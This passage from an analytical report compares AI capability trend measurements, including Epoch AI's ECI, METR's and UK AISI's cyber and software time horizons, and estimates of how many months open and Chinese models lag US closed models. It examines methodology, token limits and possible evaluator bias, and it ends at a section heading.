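Epoch AI's *FAQ* treats a change in the ECI's slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. This requires a point to represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. The critic replied that the spacing of ECI scores depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as capability rises, differing only in difficulty and slope. A different assumption would leave the models in the same order but might change the measured rate of progress.

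Many new benchmarks also appeared from 2024 onwards, at about the time of the bend, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the ECI measures a blend of skills, these additions shifted the blend towards what reasoning models do best. The critic found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and took this as a sign of such a shift.

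The argument about METR concerns the switch from SWAA's very short tasks to HCAST's longer ones. An HCAST task resembles a chain of small steps that must all succeed. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 98% to 99% raises its success rate on a 50-step chain from 36% to 61%. Steady progress could therefore look slow on SWAA and fast on HCAST. WeirdML would show no bend because it is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply.

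The dates count against this explanation for METR. The critic placed the change at a score of about 25% on METR's suite. In the METR results that Epoch AI published, GPT-4 already averaged 36% in March 2023, so the leading models had passed this point at least a year before the supposed bend.

Those results also show fast growth well after the change from SWAA to HCAST. The best horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 30 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October 2024 version, doubling about every 7.8 months. It then rose to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every 4.0 months. These rates are based on only three models, but the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would make growth before October 2024 look too fast, so correcting for it would make the later speed-up larger.

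The objection is stronger for the ECI, which estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties from the same results. IRT can adjust for some benchmarks separating models more sharply than others, but a single capability score can't show whether newer benchmarks test different skills.

### Reasoning models as a real shared cause

The bend may instead appear in several series because reasoning models really were better at both software and mathematics. Comparing models of the same age supports this explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, on 14 April 2025, and the reasoning model o3 two days later. Their ECI scores were 137.4 and 146.8, with 90% intervals that do not overlap. The gap equals about eight months of progress at 14 points a year. The two models came out in the same week, so the gap can't come entirely from new benchmarks making later models look better.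 New benchmarks could still exaggerate it if a large share of the tests reward reasoning.

Epoch AI cautioned that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately tried to improve. Programs can check answers in these fields automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct results. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Epoch AI also noted that "reasoning" covers several changes made within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer.

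The evidence for a speed-up is therefore fairly good in programming and mathematics but much weaker for AI in general. A shift in the benchmarks towards reasoning would not necessarily make the ECI misleading, because harder work may require more reasoning. But showing that it does would require tasks outside the fields where developers concentrate their training.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

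Analysts could refit the ECI without the mathematics benchmarks, METR's horizons and WeirdML, and check whether the bend remains. They could also use the same set of benchmarks for the whole period, so that any bend could not come from adding new ones. This is difficult because most benchmarks from 2023 are too easy for the models of 2025, and most newer ones are too hard for older models.

WeirdML is useful because its shallow slope lets it cover a wide range of ability. Under Epoch AI's parameters, expected scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points, compared with 13 for ARC-AGI. Running more models from before September 2024 on WeirdML, many of which are open and still available, would show whether the straight trend is real or due to a lack of early data. Retesting old and new models with tools and more attempts would check Epoch AI's explanation. If the trend then bent upwards,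 the restrictions had probably hidden a speed-up.

Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering can't show whether progress sped up in each field. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the scores use benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general ECI, and are scaled so that every field rises at the same overall pace. A long-run speed-up in the general ECI would therefore appear in both scores, whether or not both fields had sped up.

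If ECI points became easier to gain after 2024, progress among non-reasoning models should have sped up too. Epoch AI found a slower trend for them, which is evidence against such a general distortion. It doesn't rule out a shift towards reasoning tests, which would mainly favour reasoning models. Testing for that shift requires benchmarks outside programming and mathematics that stay unchanged and can measure models from 2023 to 2026. Epoch AI said its study was limited mainly by a shortage of benchmarks that cover enough model releases.

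## The UK institute's cyber trend and METR's software trend

AISI's cyber time horizon comes closer to a replication of METR's work than the ECI does, because AISI used its own tasks, ran the models itself and relied on its own experts for human completion times. AISI's latest estimate is that the horizon has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's results for the same period. But AISI borrowed METR's method, and some of METR's own tasks test cybersecurity.

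### How AISI measures a cyber time horizon

AISI bases the horizon on its "narrow cyber suite", a collection of self-contained hacking problems. In each, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, for example by attacking a website or working out how a program behaves without seeing its source code. The suite had 96 tasks by July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used 70 of them to compare open and closed models. Of those 70, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and 8 require a specialist with at least ten years in the field.

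For the December 2025 report, AISI took the length of every task from experts' estimates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by May 2026 the institute had timed experts on more than a third of the tasks but still used estimates for the rest. METR has measured times for about 71% of its tasks.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. This keeps results comparable over time, but the limit is low. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on company networks, and finds that performance would probably still improve with more.

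The May post focuses on 80% reliability. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the token limit, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. METR's 50% horizon for the same model was 122 minutes on TH1, and 80% horizons are typically about a fifth as long, which would put the model's 80% horizon at about 24 minutes. The 16- and 24-minute figures are surprisingly close, given how much horizons depend on the choice of tasks and people.

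Only six tasks in the suite take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt within the token limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the limit. Because there were so few failures, the upper bounds of both models' confidence intervals are very high. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate horizons.

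### The revision from 8 months to 4.7

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% reliability, or 5.9-fold growth a year.

AISI called this an acceleration, but the two estimates cover different periods. The trend in the December report starts in early 2023, whereas the 4.7-month doubling time applies only from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If the horizon was already doubling every 4.7 months from September 2024, it would have doubled twice by mid-2025. An average doubling time of 8 months from early 2023 to mid-2025 implies about 3.75 doublings, which leaves about 1.7 for the first 20 months, or one every 12 months. A single speed-up in late 2024 could therefore produce both figures, with no further acceleration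 between November and February.

AISI had also described the 8 months as an estimated upper bound. One reason to expect a shorter doubling time is that, for some models released before 2025, AISI tested later versions but plotted the results at the original release dates. If the later versions were better, the early part of the trend is too high and growth since then looks slower than it was. The new human timings may also have changed the result. Fitting the February data from early 2023 onwards would show how much of the revision comes from the change of period.

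The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since dropping any single model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A confidence interval would be wider because it would also include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from the human times.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were then well above the trend. AISI did not know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and the results near the top of its suite are too imprecise to show which.

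### Where the 4.2 months came from

AISI estimated the doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, using 80% horizons for leading models from o1-preview onwards, as it explains in a footnote. METR did not publish the figure, but *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, an article on the news site Help Net Security, attributes it to METR.

AISI wrote that rapid growth was consistent across the models, methods and "independent data we examined". METR's runs are independent of AISI's in that METR carried them out on its own tasks. But AISI chose which of them to compare with its own trend, and other choices would have changed the comparison. METR had published doubling times for its 50% horizons on TH1.1 that range from about 6.5 months since 2019 to 2.9 months since 2024. AISI's 4.7 months is 28% shorter than the first figure and 62% longer than the second.

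Using the same starting point and reliability for both series was the right way to compare them, but it means the close match applies to one period and one level of reliability.

The two series agree less well about Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found that it substantially exceeded the cyber trend, but adding it to METR's results shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version to be at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Two months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, that would grow to nearly 17 hours in two months, so METR's estimate for Mythos Preview is close to its trend.

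METR might have missed a jump, since only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. AISI's results also include a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better on cyber tasks than the version AISI tested first. The two groups may therefore have measured different versions of Mythos Preview. Either way, METR's data provide little support for a break above the trend in April 2026.

### What the two series share

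The table compares the two set-ups around the time of AISI's May post.

| | AISI's cyber suite | METR's TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 96 (July 2026) | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 6 | 31 |
| Human times | Over a third measured | About 71% measured |
| Token limit | 2.5 million per attempt | METR checks that the limit was sufficient |
| Scaffold | A simple agent | Chosen for each model |
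| Evaluation software | Inspect | Inspect |

Neither organisation has named a task that is in both suites, but AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks and METR keeps most of its suite private, so overlap can't be ruled out. A few shared tasks would matter little. By the formula used earlier for TH1 and TH1.1, ten would create a correlation of 10/√(96 × 228), or 0.07, between the two suites' errors. Overlap among the longest tasks would matter more, because those tasks largely determine the horizons of the strongest models. If AISI's 6 longest tasks and METR's 31 had three in common, the correlation for that part of the scale would be 0.22.

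The suites also overlap in content. METR describes its tasks as primarily software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of task lengths that mattered most for leading models. Most of them were machine-learning problems or "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI also uses capture-the-flag challenges. So part of the agreement is between two measurements of hacking ability, which makes it better evidence about hacking and weaker evidence about software work in general.

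The same post argues that developers train their models for exactly these tasks, and that OpenAI has said explicitly that it does so for its Codex models. Such training would raise both horizons even if the models improved less at securing or attacking a real network.

The two trends may also plausibly agree because they share a cause, which would make the agreement informative. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports AISI's suggestion that hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. AISI suggested this after a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, close to Mythos Preview's 68.6%. If AISI is right, cyber and software horizons should grow at similar rates, and a large gap between AISI's trend and METR's would have suggested a problem with one of them. But if developers worked on hacking separately, the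 two rates could easily differ, and similar doubling times might be a coincidence.

### Errors that could come from the common method

AISI's experts and METR's contractors are different people, so a few unusually slow testers in one group would not affect the other group's times. The level of a horizon depends heavily on who is timed. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) applied METR's method to a hacking competition, using the teams' times as the human times. Its estimates of the AI horizon changed with the percentage of top teams it counted as experts.

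Using different testers doesn't protect the two doubling times from an error that grows with task length, because both groups rely largely on estimates for their longest tasks. It also wouldn't necessarily remove distortions at the short end, such as the nearly flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. METR's best 50% horizon in October 2024 was 30 minutes, which puts its 80% horizon at about 6 minutes by METR's usual ratio of one fifth. AISI's 80% horizon was 16 minutes with Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year later. Both trends therefore passed through the 2-to-30-minute range during the period AISI compared.

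If the flat stretch exists because people spend much of a short task reading instructions, AISI's timings may well have it too, and both trends would overstate how much the models improved. If it comes from the tasks METR selected, AISI's trend should not have it. Plotting success rates on AISI's tasks against human time could settle which explanation is right.

The 80% horizon is also sensitive to how analysts fit the curve. In a note for METR, Alexander Barry found that reasonable alternatives could double it for recent models. Doubling the horizon at the end of a 17-month trend, but not at the start, would shorten METR's doubling time from 4.2 months to about 3.4 and AISI's from 4.7 to about 3.7. Barry tested only METR's data, so the effect on AISI's could be smaller, but a shared fitting method could move both figures in the same direction.

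### How much it matters that both use Inspect

METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both Inspect and Vivaria, its previous system. The results give an idea of how much evaluation software can affect a horizon. The 50% horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
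| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Three horizons fell and two rose, and their geometric mean fell by about 6%. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria across the tasks. METR took this as a sign that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and the wording of their instructions. Average scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31. Only three of these task-level differences were statistically significant, and METR saw no systematic pattern among the outliers.

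METR compared three models on the TH1.1 suite and found even smaller differences between Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes with Vivaria and 5 with Inspect, and the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 changed by less than 3%.

The software affects a comparison of doubling times only if it changes the slope. Fitting a line to the five TH1 horizons by release date gives a doubling time of about 4.0 months with Vivaria and 3.4 with Inspect, a gap of about 15%. Without GPT-4o, which came out before the period AISI compared, the gap is about 9%, and much of that is probably random variation between runs. Inspect is therefore unlikely to explain why both trends show rapid growth.

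The comparison can't reveal a fault that Inspect and Vivaria share. It also provides little evidence about bugs in the parts of Inspect that only cyber tasks use. AISI has built a separate framework for these tasks on top of Inspect, called Inspect Cyber, and an error in it would affect AISI's results but not necessarily METR's.

METR's side of the comparison is not entirely based on Inspect either. METR ran o1-preview, the first model in AISI's calculation, on the TH1.1 tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the model. If Vivaria overstated o1-preview's horizon by 20%, the growth since then would look slightly too slow. Correcting the error would shorten the 4.2-month doubling time by about a quarter of a month if the trend were calculated from only the first and last models, and by less if a line were fitted to all of them.

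### The effect of the token limit

The token limit probably has a larger effect than the software. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method to cyber tasks and tested GPT-5.3 Codex with limits of two million and ten million tokens. The higher limit raised the model's 50% horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, or by nearly 1.8 doublings.

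AISI says that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, so a fixed limit slows the measured growth. Suppose that AISI's limit cuts the latest model's horizon by 1.8 doublings, as the lower limit did in the Lyptus study, and doesn't affect the earliest model. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months gives 3.6 doublings over 17 months. Adding the missing 1.8 would make 5.4 doublings, or one about every 3.2 months. That is well below the 4.2 months from METR, which checks whether each model had enough tokens.

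The real correction may be smaller, because the Lyptus study used different tasks and 50% reliability. Even so, the match between 4.7 and 4.2 months may partly come from a token limit that slows AISI's trend. A better scaffold would have much the same effect as a higher limit. In an AISI experiment on separate development tasks, the best scaffold needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate.

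### Other cyber trends

The Lyptus study is a check on AISI's trend. It used 291 tasks and drew on ten security professionals for its time estimates. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* lists seven benchmarks in the study, including CyBench and the NYU collection of capture-the-flag challenges. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024, so this series also shows faster recent growth.

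The study grew out of Sean Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), which reported a doubling time of roughly 5 months across five cyber benchmarks. The best models Peters tested had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes in June 2025, while AISI's best in mid-2025 was over an hour, at least ten times as long. Peters gave each model a single attempt without letting it work through the task in steps, which probably explains some of the gap. Because Peters and AISI measured cyber ability with the same method at about the same time and still got horizons at least ten times apart, the similarity between METR's and AISI's horizons for Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries little weight as evidence.

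The growth rates are closer, but they still differ widely in some comparisons. For models since 2024 at 50% reliability, Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months and METR found 2.9. Part of that twofold gap may come from the lower token limit in the Lyptus study and from METR's figure being older, without the 2026 models or the March correction. Those two numbers alone would give little reason to conclude that cyber and software progress were moving at the same pace.

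### The strength of the corroboration

AISI's trend adds considerably more to METR's than TH1.1 added to TH1, since those two suites together were worth only 1.1 to 1.3 independent suites. The errors in AISI's and METR's trends would need a correlation of about 0.5 for the two to be worth as little as 1.3 independent trends. The correlation could be lower because the tasks, people and runs are different, but the shared method and the developers' focus on coding and hacking keep it well above zero.

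The two estimates are too imprecise for their agreement to confirm a particular doubling time. METR's 95% interval for its trend since 2023 runs about 20% either side of the estimate. If the error from the choice of tasks shrinks with the square root of their number, a suite of 96 tasks would have an interval of roughly a third either side. Two trends with these intervals and the same true growth rate would come within 12% of each other, as 4.2 and 4.7 months do, about 44% of the time. This would happen about 30% of the time if one true rate were 1.2 times the other, and about 6% of the time if it were 1.5 times the other. These percentages assume unrelated errors and ignore the token limit. A trend covering only 17 months is also less precise than METR's longer one.

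The match is therefore reasonable evidence against a large error specific to METR's tasks, such as one that made growth look 50% too fast. We can't use it to distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of five, and an error in the shared method could make both the UK institute's and METR's figures wrong. The match also predates TH2, so it doesn't directly check METR's newer figure of 3.6 months.

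METR could make the comparison more informative by calculating its trend separately for its cybersecurity tasks and its other tasks. If the other tasks also gave about 4.2 months, AISI's result would be better evidence that progress in cyber and in other software work has the same cause. If only the cybersecurity tasks did, the two organisations' results would confirm each other only on cybersecurity.

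## Estimates of how far open and Chinese models lag behind

Evaluators also use capability series to estimate how long other models take to catch up with the leaders. They usually do this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or for Chinese models. The main published estimates of this capability lag range from about two to eight months.

| Estimate | Who is behind whom | Data | Lag in months |
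|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open behind closed | ECI | 3 |
| AISI, December 2025 | Open behind closed | Artificial Analysis index | 4 |
| AISI, December 2025 | Open behind closed | METR's time horizons | 8 at most |
| Epoch AI, models to December 2025 | Chinese behind US | ECI | 7 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind US | CAISI's own suite | 8 |
| DeepSeek, according to CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind US | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | 2 |
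| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open behind closed | ECI | 4 |

Three of the seven estimates come from the ECI. AISI calculated its two figures from METR's results and from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from a set of benchmarks. Anyone who cites AISI's eight-month estimate alongside METR's chart is therefore citing METR's runs twice.

### Open against closed, and Chinese against American

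Epoch AI notes that Chinese models lag by a similar amount to open models because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading US models are closed. The two groups don't fully overlap, since Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a closed Chinese model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight American one.

According to the ECI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so the open and Chinese lags are measured against the same models. The open group includes nearly all the best Chinese models as well as American and French ones, so its lag should be about the same as the Chinese lag or shorter. Epoch AI found a lag of three months for open models and seven months for Chinese models over nearly the same period. Part of the difference dates from 2023 and early 2024, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, when GPT-4 was 14 months old.

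News reports can combine the two comparisons. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes its figure to a Mozilla report and describes it as the gap between Chinese open models and the US frontier. Epoch AI's figure for open models from any country is also four months, so a reader could easily confuse the two figures.

### When one model counts as having matched another

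The estimates also count the lag differently. CAISI counts from the release of a US model that performs about as well as the Chinese one. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the leading model was no better than the one being compared. That date is later because a model usually stays in the lead for some time after its release.

The Chinese company Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In Epoch AI's data it scores 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5's release, but only five counting from the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out.

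For its May estimate, Epoch AI also counted statistical ties as matches. It refitted the index on many random samples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of those samples. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would have raised the average lag from four months to six. The tie rule makes poorly measured models look closer to the frontier, because a model with few scores has a wide margin of error and so beats the closed model in more of the samples.

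By contrast, Epoch AI lengthens its estimate by averaging the lag over every day, including the days just before a new open model comes out, when the lag is longest. If a new leading open model appears every three months, the average is about six weeks longer than the lag on release days.

Measuring the gap in points avoids having to decide what counts as a match. From January to May 2026, the best open model was on average 8 ECI points behind the best closed one, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The leaders gain 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Its results are therefore much closer to CAISI's estimate of eight months than its headline figure of four months would imply, and the counting rules explain much of the difference between the two figures.

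Point gaps from different versions of the index are harder to compare. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the gap at around 7 points and said it was similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In the May data, those two models are less than 3 points apart.

### AISI's four and eight months

AISI calculated both of its figures the same way, by measuring the time from each leading closed model's release until the first open model matched or passed it. The way it measured lag therefore can't explain why the lag was twice as long on METR's tasks as on the Artificial Analysis index, which at the time combined eight benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, multilingual skills and reasoning.

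AISI offered two possible explanations. Developers behind the leaders may train more heavily for mainstream benchmarks like those in the index, in which case the index understates the lag. Or open models may struggle more with long, multi-step tasks, in which case both figures could be right for the kinds of tasks they cover.

AISI also described the eight months as an upper bound. One possible reason is that METR doesn't test every open model, so an untested one may have matched a closed model earlier. But the figure could also be too low. AISI's charts mark several closed models that no open model had matched by the third quarter of 2025, and an average of how long open models took to catch up would leave those out.

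### How CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 eight months behind

CAISI fitted its one-parameter IRT model, in which every question has the same slope, to the individual questions in 16 benchmarks, using results from 35 models. It gave equal weight to each of its five subject domains and to each benchmark within a domain. Without those weights, the 489 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified would count for far more than the 30 questions in OTIS AIME.

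CAISI lists nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Domain | Access | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Software | Private | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 |
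| GPQA Diamond | Science | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99 | 94 | 96 |

On six of the nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, averaging 88% to Opus's 87%. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, less than three months before DeepSeek V4. These six benchmarks therefore suggest a lag close to the two months implied by DeepSeek's own tests, in which V4 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. The two organisations disagree mainly about which tests to use.

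The longer lag comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 scored 14 to 17 percentage points below Opus 4.6. Applying CAISI's weights to just these nine benchmarks gives those three half of the total weight. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 get a fifth each, because each is the only benchmark in its domain, and PortBench gets a tenth. With equal weights, the three would get a third.

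CAISI and the ECI share three benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and OTIS AIME), and the ECI also includes ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. The overlap with the Artificial Analysis index is harder to count, but it includes GPQA. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) lists GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, among the components of the index's version 4.1. CAISI also uses Humanity's Last Exam, but only to place older models on its scale.

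CAISI's nine benchmarks share three with the ECI, which has a typical 20. The formula used for METR's two suites would give a correlation of 3/√(9 × 20), or about 0.22. CAISI's weights lower this to about 0.16, because the shared benchmarks count for relatively little. V4 is also close to Opus 4.6 on the three shared benchmarks. The overlap therefore can't explain why CAISI's estimated lag of eight months is similar to Epoch AI's estimate of seven for Chinese models.

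The tests on which V4 trails may simply be better at separating the strongest models from the rest, whoever made them, so its results don't necessarily mean that DeepSeek trained it for public tests. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, has almost the same profile. It is within six points of Opus 4.6 on the six benchmarks where V4 matches Opus, and behind by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 19 on PortBench. (CAISI's run of GPT-5.4 mini on ARC-AGI-2 had technical problems.) CTF-Archive-Diamond is also public, so keeping tests private cannot explain V4's low score there. That score is less certain than the others, because CAISI tested V4 on only some of the challenges and estimated the rest with IRT.

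### Five lags for one model

Estimates of lag are easier to compare when they concern the same model. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several evaluators tested it within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's and its cyber ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6's.

| Measurement | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
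|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, calculated by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

Like DeepSeek, Z.ai assessed its own model more favourably, placing GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8.

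The Artificial Analysis index gives the shortest lag, as it did in AISI's 2025 comparison. The two results, 3.4 and 4 months, come from different models and different versions of the index, but the same company chose the benchmarks for both. If its approach to choosing them favours open models, the two results are only weak confirmation of each other.

The agreement on cyber ability is stronger evidence because the two institutes used different tasks. AISI used 70 of its own, and CAISI used CTF-Archive-Diamond, ExploitBench (a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks) and two older benchmarks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four of its difficulty levels, and also when it used a much higher token limit and its full set of 96 tasks. But the institutes had only a few closed models to choose from. If one institute had matched GLM-5.2 with a neighbouring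 release instead, its estimate of the lag would have been about six months (GPT-5.2) or three and a half months (GPT-5.4).

AISI's two cyber results also help to choose between its explanations from 2025. AISI wrote both kinds of test itself, so heavier training for mainstream benchmarks probably doesn't explain the difference between them. The simulated attacks require a long chain of steps. The main one has 32 and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did worse there than on the short tasks, as one would expect if open models struggle with long work. AISI considers this result weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

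CAISI's estimate of the overall lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 to six for GLM-5.2, but the two models have similar scores. In the July assessment, they were within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks run on both, and GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead on the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond. Yet the US model that CAISI matched with GLM-5.2 is four months newer than the one it matched with V4. CAISI changed its benchmarks between the two estimates, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding ExploitBench, so part of the apparent narrowing may come from that change. It also ran the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower.

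AISI also reported that the gap had narrowed. Its internal tests put open models 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks through most of 2025, compared with 4 to 7 months in July 2026. AISI warned that the narrower gap did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

In October, Barry compared Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with closed models on a cybersecurity version of the ECI and found a lag of 6-7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, suggest a slightly shorter lag in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They wrote that other models able to build complete attacks on their own, as Mythos Preview could, had arrived five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a stake in the comparison, since it sells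 closed models and was criticising a competitor's safeguards.

Two other tests give lags in the same range. The Decoder reported that the Lyptus study of cyber time horizons found open models about 5.7 months behind. The horizon was doubling about every 5.7 months, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as those the best closed models could handle. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on its own test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, a task very different from both hacking and ordinary coding benchmarks.

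### Private tests and a government with a stake

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the headline of its September 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models included the words "Shortcomings and Risks". The Decoder also noted that the gap widens on CAISI's chart but has stayed fairly steady on the Artificial Analysis index. Both can be correct. CAISI wrote that the US frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, and a constant lag in months becomes a wider gap in points if the leaders speed up.

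CAISI's evaluation responds to the suspicion of bias by stating that CAISI committed to its overall suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. This would have prevented CAISI from dropping tests on which V4 did well, but CAISI had already tested several Chinese models and could still have included tests on which it expected them to do badly. For five of the nine benchmarks, CAISI refers readers to its September 2025 evaluation, which shows that it had been using them for months. It cites no earlier record for the other four, which include the three that V4 did worst on. The commitment also covered only one evaluation, and CAISI changed the suite within ten weeks.

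The complaint that outsiders can't run the tests fully applies only to PortBench, which only CAISI holds and which makes up about a tenth of the weight. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created ARC-AGI-2, holds that benchmark's semi-private tasks and can test V4 itself, though its official scores use a different average from CAISI's.

Estimates from organisations that don't have CAISI's stake, and that don't depend on its choice of tests, also make serious bias less likely. The ECI puts Kimi K2.6 more than eight months behind if one counts from the release of the matched model, as CAISI does. METR's tasks gave a lag of up to eight months in 2025.

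Private tests make a series more independent because developers can't train on the questions and other evaluators don't use them. Errors from leaked answers or from another group's tasks therefore don't carry over. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI probably understates the lag, both because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and because leading companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. Private tests of released models would not fix the second problem.

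Because PortBench is private, outsiders have less chance of finding mistakes in it. A broken task or a scoring error could unfairly lower one model's score, and only CAISI could discover it. The faulty problems in FrontierMath showed that such errors do occur. Anyone can inspect a public test for these faults, but nobody outside a company can easily tell how much training on similar questions raised its model's score.

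A second evaluator could check a private test without publishing it. AISI and CAISI have already worked together in this way. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, on ExploitBench and on AISI's 32-step simulated attack. K3 completed 17 steps of the attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. The joint assessment is a single measurement, although two institutes published it, and K3's overall cyber score comes only from ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. A joint assessment also wouldn't satisfy a critic who distrusts governments as evaluators. To satisfy that critic, CAISI would have to let a non-governmental group such as METR or Epoch AI inspect PortBench and run V4 on it.

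## How official reports and the press repeat the same measurements

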